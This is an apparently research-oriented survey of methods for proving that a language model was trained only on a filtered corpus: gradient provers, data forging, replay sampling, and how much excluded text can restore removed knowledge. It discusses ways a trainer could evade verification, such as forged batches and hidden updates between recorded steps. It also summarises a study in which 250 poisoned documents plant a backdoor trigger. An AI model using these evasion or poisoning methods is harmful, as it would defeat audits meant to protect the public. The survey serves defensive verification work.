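Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving each multiply-and-add requires 90 constraints. Proving the training of a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore require about 1.6 × 10²⁷ constraints. At a billion constraints a second, the proof would take about 50 billion years.

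Gradient provers avoid most of this work by checking a whole product at once. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10), and compares two results:

A·(B·r) = A·(65, 87) = (239, 543)

C·r = (239, 543)

If the trainer had changed the 19 to 20, the second result would begin with 240. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but this check takes only 3n². For n = 16,384, that is about 5,500 times fewer. The sumcheck protocol extends the idea to matrices that the verifier sees only as commitments. Functions such as softmax are hard to express with additions and multiplications, so the trainer uses a lookup argument to show that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct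 pairs.

The check requires A·(B·r) and (A·B)·r to be exactly equal, but a GPU rounds after each floating-point operation, which breaks the equality. Gradient provers therefore work with scaled integers. For instance, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every number by 2¹⁶ and stores it as a 32-bit integer.

A proof of this kind describes a training run done in integer arithmetic. If a developer trained its model in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in pretraining, the weights would differ from the proved ones after the first step. For the proof to match, the developer would have to pretrain the model in the prover's number format, and no gradient prover discussed here has done that for a language model.

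### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a model with one weight per input feature. Two later papers report different times for these proofs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records, including the training itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues, who say they reran the code on their own hardware, report 600 seconds for the proof and another 3,690 for the commitment in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Both papers report a 350-megabyte proof for a model with about a thousand weights.

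Sun and colleagues moved to neural networks, where their main obstacle was the ReLU activation function. The trainer commits to the sign and absolute value of each ReLU input, which determine both the output and the gradient that flows back. Because these values are committed, the prover can stack similar operations from many layers and steps and prove them together, instead of working through the layers in order. Proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds per step, and stacking 1,024 steps cut this to 0.86 seconds per step. But verification still takes 0.19 seconds per step, so checking a run of 143,000 steps, as many as Pythia's, would take about seven and a half hours even for this small network.

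Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) recursively combines the proofs of successive training steps, so the verifier checks one small proof no matter how long the run was. This makes the prover much slower, at about 15 minutes per step for an image network with 10 million weights.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of LoRA fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In *VeriLoRA*, these matrices modify only one projection in each attention layer. For a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, but it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

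VeriLoRA does not include a loader proof. In its protocol, the trainer samples each batch from the dataset, but none of the listed proofs covers that step, and the formal description of the commitment mentions the weights but not the data. A trainer with a filtered corpus would need to add a commitment to each batch and a membership proof.

zkLLMPoT (zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models) proves the loss of a finished checkpoint on test text, but does not prove any training step. The trainer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the text. Liang and colleagues say they leave out the backward pass and the optimiser, which is why the amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of training. Their proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, made on synthetic numbers. They did not time a complete proof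 on real text.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg et al. | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | One pass over the data | 72 or 600 seconds |
| zkDL | Eight hidden layers, 10 million weights | One step on 64 images | 0.86 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million weights | One step on 16 images | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
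| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | No training, only the loss on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

All five use scaled and rounded numbers. The times come from different machines and different kinds of network, so the thousandfold gap between zkDL and Kaizen is weak evidence of which design is better.

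Liao and colleagues describe their prover as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* repeats the figure. The slowdown appears smaller in Liao and colleagues' own measurements. For the model with 3 billion weights, proving took 122 seconds and training took 0.89 seconds, a factor of 137, or 312 with the commitment included. The factor would probably be higher for pretraining, because large batches let a GPU process each example faster and because every weight needs a gradient.

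Even a 137-fold overhead is prohibitive for frontier training, where it would raise the cost of a $100 million run to about $14 billion. At the 500,000-fold overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from Baker and colleagues, the same run would cost $50 trillion.

Smaller models are closer to feasible. If each of Pythia's 146 million training examples took 122 seconds to prove, 1,000 A100 GPUs could prove the run in about seven months. In pretraining, the trainer would also have to commit to all the weights again after each step, but at 156 seconds per commitment this would add only about 258 GPU-days. The estimate is still too low because it leaves out the gradients for the weights that LoRA freezes.

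### Proving a property of the result

zkLLMPoT could contribute something to the evidence about a filtered corpus. The auditor might choose hazardous documents as the test text, and the trainer could not adjust the model to them because it has already committed to the weights. Liang and colleagues suggest using the loss on a single sequence as a sign of memorisation. The proof would guarantee the loss figure without revealing the weights, but its meaning would be as uncertain as in any other membership test.

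*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves a more informative property, but only for simpler models whose loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl. The trainer proves that the final model lies within a stated distance of the best possible model for the committed data, rather than proving each training step. The size of the statement being proved does not depend on the number of steps.

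Suppose a model has one weight and the corpus has two examples, with losses (w − 2)² and (w − 4)². The total loss is lowest at w = 3. Adding an excluded example with loss (w − 9)² would move the minimum to 5. If the trainer has to prove that w is within 0.1 of 3, a model with w = 5 cannot pass. The initial weights, the order of the batches and any hidden steps do not matter, because the optimum depends only on the data. Excluded text could have moved the final weight by at most the permitted distance.

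This would be ideal for a filtered corpus, since it makes the history of the run irrelevant. It would also address part of Tan and colleagues' motivation, which was that a trainer can bias a model by choosing the random seed while still following the declared algorithm. But a language model's loss is not convex. It has a vast number of low points, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, so the verifier still needs evidence about the path training took.

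### Proofs that tolerate rounding

If a proof system could handle approximate arithmetic, developers would not have to train in integers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards this in November, with a protocol in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. The verifier always accepts an honest proof if the claimed output is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects a claim that is further away than a larger distance Δ. There is no guarantee either way for claims between those distances.

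Ordinary proof systems rely on the fact that, over a finite field, a false equation almost never holds at a random point. With real numbers, the two sides can easily be close without being equal. If the verifier merely relaxed each check a little, a dishonest prover could shrink its error in every round until it fell within the allowance. Das and colleagues prevent this by choosing all the random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how much an error shrinks. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer.

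The result is theoretical and gives bounds, not timings. It covers circuits of additions and multiplications, so softmax and similar functions would need separate treatment. The analysis also requires high precision, because the number of extra bits grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the calculation. If each layer needed only one extra bit, a calculation 100 layers deep would have a Δ₀ about 10³⁰ times smaller than Δ, whereas a bfloat16 number has only eight significant bits. The analysis shows that this precision is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so a practical protocol might need less.

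Tolerance would also weaken the link between an update and its data. A verifier who accepts any result within Δ of the correct one also accepts every other batch whose update falls within Δ. Replay on GPUs that don't reproduce a calculation bit for bit has the same problem.

### How another batch could pass

In the one-weight model, a trainer who used x = 1, y = 9 and recorded x = 2, y = 6 would pass every check, because both examples give the same update. Researchers call this data forging and first studied it in connection with machine unlearning, where a company must remove a person's data from a model and show that it has done so.

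Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, gave the general argument that an update need not identify its batch. An ordinary update uses the average gradient over a batch, and averages of many random examples tend to be alike. If the gradients of single examples have a spread of σ, the average gradients of two random batches of b examples are about σ√(2/b) apart. This distance shrinks towards zero as b grows, so for any fixed tolerance above zero, one random batch can almost certainly stand in for another if both are large enough.

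However, the batch may have to be enormous. With σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, random batches of 1,024 examples lead to weights about 0.0004 apart. To reduce that distance to one millionth, each batch would need 200 million examples. A trainer can do better than chance by searching for a close match, so the practical question is how close such a search gets.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, tried to produce false training records on a large scale. They used models with 62,000 to 5.75 million weights, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, they produced a record that omitted the image and that they judged valid.

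A record counted as valid if it produced weights close to the real ones and membership tests gave the same answers for both. That is a weak standard for a verifier who replays individual steps. The forgeries show that an owner can cast doubt on a membership test, but not that a forged step would pass a careful replay.

Kong and colleagues also found that they could not forge records for outliers, examples unlike anything else in the data. They proved this for a simple case in logistic regression, where an example's gradient is a multiple of the example itself. If every permitted example has a zero in its third position, none of them can produce the same gradient as (1, 2, 5).

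This limit favours a developer with a thorough filter. If the filter removes a whole subject, an excluded document on that subject is an outlier, and the trainer has no similar text to record in its place. A filter that removes only some of the documents on a subject leaves plenty of substitutes in the corpus.

### Forged updates compared with hardware noise

In 2023, Baluta and colleagues responded to the early work by rejecting any tolerance for differences. They argued that if the verifier has the original seeds, software and hardware, a replay should match exactly, so any difference points to forgery. They proved that the existing forging methods could not produce an exact match for the models and data they studied.

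A verifier often lacks the original hardware, though, and has to allow for some noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured how large the noise is and whether forged updates could hide in it. They trained four models, recomputed each step ten times from the saved weights, and recorded the largest distance between the original and the recomputed weights. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, that distance never exceeded about one millionth. With 16-bit formats it was larger:

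| Model and data | Weights | Largest noise, float16 | Largest noise, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 0.000004 | 0.00012 |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 0.000009 | 0.00007 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 0.00005 | Not given |
| VGG-mini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise with 32-bit numbers and float16. With bfloat16 it was 100 times the noise. A verifier who had measured the noise would have caught all these forgeries.

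Replacing a single example is easier, because the unchanged examples in the batch dilute the difference. With 32-bit numbers and one example replaced out of 2,000, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. With bfloat16 and one example replaced out of 100, it ranged from one to ten times the noise.

That last result is the most relevant to pretraining, which commonly uses bfloat16 and large batches. A trainer who hid one excluded example in a batch of 1,024 would have to disguise less than 0.1% of the update. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries are easy to detect, but their evidence is strong for whole batches and much weaker for single examples in low-precision training. Their largest model is also hundreds of times smaller than the smallest one that VeriLoRA handles.

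The forger's success also depended on how well the model already predicted the example. An example with a low loss has a small gradient, so another example with a small gradient is a good substitute. A new example with a high loss is much harder to replace. This is mildly reassuring for a filtered corpus, since the examples that would teach the model most are the hardest to disguise.

A verifier who sets the tolerance too low will reject honest trainers. Suliman and colleagues compared two GPUs, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. For the LeNet model, the noise was about 10⁻⁸ when the same GPU repeated the step and 10⁻⁷ when the other one did. With a deterministic setting, the same GPU reproduced the weights perfectly, but the difference between the two GPUs rose to 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸, set after testing one type of GPU, would therefore reject an honest trainer who had used the other. The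 exact repetition that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require would avoid this problem.

### Whether an exact match is possible

A gradient proof in integers has no hardware noise, so a forged batch has to give exactly the right result. Suliman and colleagues studied when two batches can have identical gradients. For a fully connected classifier and a batch of one, they proved that it cannot happen, because the gradient determines both the input and its label. (The model with one weight escapes this rule because it is not such a classifier.)

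Larger batches leave more room for a different batch to produce the same gradient. Let d be the number of values in each input, b the batch size and h the width of the first layer. If d·b > h·(d + b), infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues give an example with 32 digit images of 784 pixels and a first layer of 8 units. The left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so the condition holds. With a layer of 100 units, the right side would be 81,600 and the condition would fail. It always fails if the first layer is at least as wide as the input. However, failing the condition does not rule out a forgery.

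These other batches are usually useless to a forger because they contain impossible data, such as images with pixel values outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find one made of valid images and conjecture that doing so may be infeasible. A filtered corpus constrains the forger further, because every substitute must be an example already committed under the Merkle root.

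*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of the set of possible substitutes. The bounds hold however the trainer sampled the batches, and whether a forger replaces a whole batch or only the unwanted examples. But they require a smooth loss and inputs that can vary continuously, as pixel brightness roughly does, so they do not carry over directly to text, which consists of separate tokens.

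With integer proofs, rounding could let two batches with slightly different gradients produce identical weights. If a weight can move only in steps of 1/65,536, as the scale in zkDL suggests, swapping one example may change the exact update by too little to alter the stored number. Suliman and colleagues' results concern exact gradients, so they do not cover this case. But if the trainer can swap out an excluded example without changing any stored weight, that example had the same effect on the model as its substitute would have had.

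### When every example is permitted

The implications of an exact forgery depend on the verifier's concern. Someone who has asked a company to delete their record wants to know whether the company used it. A verifier worried about hazardous knowledge cares more about what the model learned, and if a permitted batch leads to exactly the same weights, the model contains nothing that batch could not have taught it. However, the trainer may have chosen the permitted batch so that its harmless documents together move the weights in the direction that an excluded document would.

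Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that the order of the training data can by itself change what a model learns. But according to Suliman and colleagues, later researchers tried to steer a model from random initial weights to a particular set of final weights by ordering valid batches, and judged the attempt unlikely to succeed. Influencing only the model's behaviour is easier, since many different sets of weights could produce the desired behaviour.

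Committing to a random order removes most of this freedom. *zkUnlearner* (2025), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, proposes picking the batches with a verifiable random function, which the trainer computes with a secret key and whose output anyone can check. By their count, a forger who picks batches of ten freely from 1,024 examples, one of them unwanted, has about 3 × 10²³ options. With verifiable sampling, an epoch has 103 batches and the trainer cannot change them.

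The difference is far greater in pretraining. There are about 10⁵⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,024 examples from Pythia's 146 million, but a fixed sampler allows only one batch at each step. As with a secret seed, the trainer must not be able to try many keys and keep the one it prefers. (The formula that Wang and colleagues give for turning a random number into a position would never select one of the examples, which an implementation should correct.)

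Random order does not help if the corpus contains what Wang and colleagues call a gradient replica, an example whose gradient is almost the same as the unwanted example's. Near-duplicates are the obvious case. A full pass over the data includes the replica in any order, and the model will learn roughly what it would have learned from the unwanted example.

To test for replicas, Wang and colleagues have the trainer prove, before each update, whether any example in the batch has a gradient within a set distance of the unwanted example's gradient. They timed this for single steps with batches of 20 to 50 examples on a desktop computer. They suggest removing the replicas too, but acknowledge that this could harm their owners and that a malicious data owner could use such requests to have legitimate data removed.

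The test would be impractical for pretraining because the trainer would have to compute a gradient for every excluded document at every step and prove each comparison. With even a thousand excluded documents, computing these gradients alone would roughly double the computation for a batch of 1,024 examples. A replica of an excluded document in the retained corpus is a document that the filter missed, and comparing the texts once, before training starts, would find many of these replicas with a small fraction of the computation.

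*zkUnlearner*, by Wang and colleagues, is more useful when a developer discovers such a document after committing to the corpus. Normally the developer would have to build a new commitment and prove that it differs from the old one only by the deletion. With *zkUnlearner*, the developer keeps the original commitment and adds a committed list with one bit per example. The gradient proof multiplies each example's contribution by its bit, so a 0 removes the example. To stop the developer from restoring it later, the protocol combines each new list with the previous one, and a bit stays 1 only if it is 1 in both. If the old list is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the developer submits 1, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 0, 0. The deletion takes effect only when the developer retrains the model from scratch and proves the new run.

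## How much excluded text an unproved part of training could carry

Most practical schemes leave a gap, such as steps that nobody replayed or a training stage outside the proof. How much a gap matters depends on how much excluded text a model must train on to regain what the filter removed. Even loose checks will probably detect the excluded text if it takes billions of tokens, but almost any gap is too large if a few pages are enough.

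### What it takes to undo a filter

The best-known measurement comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of selected material, a stage called annealing. The strictest filter dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but scored no better than chance on questions related to biological weapons when the questions did not list possible answers.

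O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, using two passes that totaled 305 million tokens. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, that comes to about 9,300 updates, which the paper rounds to 10,000. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

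These figures are the length of the attack, not the exact amount of text needed to undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues treat them as roughly that amount, and estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might succeed with less text.

Later studies measured how much of the removed text a filtered model must be trained on to match an unfiltered one, and their results differ greatly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from educational web pages. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models.

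| Study | Model size | Removed text needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights | 0.1 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion weights | Not established; resisted 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

Part of the spread probably comes from differences between the tests. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model on medical papers and stopped when it predicted other medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so the filtered one could catch up partly by picking up the style of the papers. Answering questions correctly is a harder test. None of the four studies measured whether a model could help someone cause harm, which might take more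 or less knowledge than the unfiltered model had.

It is also unclear how the amount changes with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but undoing it took a shrinking share of the pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with model size for protein models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 5 billion weights and found that half a million tokens of removed text restored less in larger models. Frontier models are far larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past a filter.

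Excluded text could also be scattered through pretraining instead of arriving in one block. Roland and colleagues simulated a filter that missed half of its targets, so that about 20 million tokens from each unwanted subject stayed among 16 billion permitted ones. On those subjects, the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. (Some of that performance comes from general language skill, which a model would have anyway.)

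The missed text was about 0.12% of the data. If the effect depends on the share of excluded text, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need about 19 billion excluded tokens for a similar effect. If it depends on the absolute amount, 20 million might be enough, which a verifier would find much harder to detect than 19 billion.

### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Whether a model learns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, depends on the absolute amount of text teaching it rather than that text's share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents that began normally, then gave the trigger, then turned to gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger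 when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The 250 planted documents do not show that 250 hazardous documents could teach a model to make a weapon. They all taught the same short rule, which the model only had to follow when one fixed phrase appeared. Knowledge of hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, and a model has to combine them to answer questions that appear in no document. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 700 times as many tokens as those 250 documents, and the filtered models still resisted it.

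Fewer than 300 million tokens might also be enough. That attack covered a broad subject, whereas a trainer might want to teach one narrow procedure and could repeat it many times. None of these studies tested how much text that would take.

### From tokens to altered steps

Suppose a trainer runs 15 trillion tokens in steps of 16 million, which makes about 940,000 steps. The 300 million tokens from *Deep Ignorance* are 0.002% of this run and would fill about 19 steps. The formula for random replay, 1 − (1 − p)^k, then gives the chance that the verifier finds at least one altered step:

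| Excluded text | Steps filled | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million tokens | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 million tokens | 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 92 million tokens | 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 300 million tokens | 19 | 17% | 86% |
| 1.4 billion tokens | 88 | 59% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that the trainer packs the excluded text into as few steps as possible. Replaying 1% of steps would probably miss even 300 million tokens of it. To have a 95% chance of detecting that amount, the verifier would have to replay about 15% of the run.

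But a model may learn less from 19 large steps than from 9,300 small ones, even with the same text. A large step averages the gradients of 16 million tokens and updates the weights once. Small steps update the weights about 490 times over the same tokens, and each update is computed from the weights left by the one before. With Adam, a common optimiser, each step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Nineteen steps at a pretraining rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ could therefore move a weight by up to about 0.006. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used a lower rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, but its 9,300 steps could move a weight by up to about 0.19, some 30 times as far. Real movements are smaller because many steps partly cancel out, so this is only a rough guide.

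Souly and colleagues found something similar with backdoors. When they packed more of the planted documents into each batch, the model had to see more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. If they are right, packing the text tightly to avoid replay also makes it less effective. Spreading it out makes it easier to catch. If 250 documents were placed in 250 different steps, a verifier who replays 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

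A trainer could avoid this trade-off by hiding all 9,300 small updates between two recorded steps. This would take as much computation as 19 ordinary steps, and a verifier who replayed 1% of steps would have a 1% chance of finding the one false transition. The verifier would have to look for other signs of hidden steps, such as an unusually large change in the weights or extra network traffic.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and Banaei and colleagues saw the effect of individual documents fade. A trainer who wants the model to retain knowledge from excluded text therefore has a reason to add that text late in training. The verifier could respond by replaying a larger share of the final steps, or all of them.

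### Stages that a pretraining proof leaves out

The gaps listed in the discussion of ZKPROV include starting weights and unrecorded later phases. A trainer who can use one of these does not have to hide anything in the recorded steps. Each part of training outside the main proof would need its own commitment:

| Part of training | How excluded text could get in | What the trainer should commit to |
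|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | An earlier run used it | The random seed, or the complete record of the earlier run |
| Later pretraining stages | The new data mix contains it | A filtered corpus for each stage |
| Fine-tuning | The examples contain it | Every example, before the stage begins |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts or search results contain it | The prompts, the outside text and the models that score answers |
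| Distillation | The teacher model learned from it | The teacher's weights and the record of its training |

The most serious omission is a proof that doesn't cover the starting weights, because they could already have been trained on any amount of excluded text. Further training on a filtered corpus does not reliably remove what they learned from it. Rathi and Radford judge that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

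Later pretraining stages are short compared with the whole run, but they use much more text than the amounts in the table. The milder of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* applied a classifier to the annealing data and removed 4.96% of the documents. If those documents were of average length, they held about 2.5 billion tokens, eight times as many as the fine-tuning attack used. Many were probably harmless, since Shilov and colleagues note that when this classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even so, a trainer who filtered only the first stage could have left more than enough hazardous text in the second stage to match the attack.

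Fine-tuning needs very little text to have a large effect. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on filtered data, then fine-tuned copies of it on single subjects, such as virology, using about 40 million tokens for each. The copies learned their subjects about as well as models that had seen the same material throughout pretraining. A verifier who checks pretraining closely but ignores fine-tuning would therefore miss the easier way to teach a model excluded material. Replaying every step of a 300-million-token fine-tuning stage would add 0.002% to the computation of the 15-trillion-token run, so there is little reason to check only a sample of the steps.

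Even fine-tuning on permitted data can undo some of a filter's effect. The models in *Deep Ignorance* did not regain hazardous knowledge from training on Wikipedia text. But when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though the unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image generators pretrained with no unsafe images and with 10% unsafe images. Fine-tuning for visual appeal narrowed the gap in their rates of unsafe output from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. Commitments for every stage can show that no excluded document entered training, but the verifier would still have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

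In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, but excluded information can still reach it through prompts, retrieved text and scores. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. If a model searches the web during training and finds an excluded document, its answers may repeat the contents, and the next update may reinforce those answers. The trainer should therefore commit to retrieved text as well as prompts, and check both with the filter. A scoring model that learned from excluded text could also influence the answers, though a single score carries far less information than a document.

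Some developers combine several of these stages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered its pretraining data, trained two teacher models, one for general ability and one for safety, and then distilled both into one model. A loader proof for Beam's pretraining would not cover either teacher's later training. The verifier would also need a record of each teacher's training, from the pretrained checkpoint to the weights used in the distillation, and a record of the distillation.
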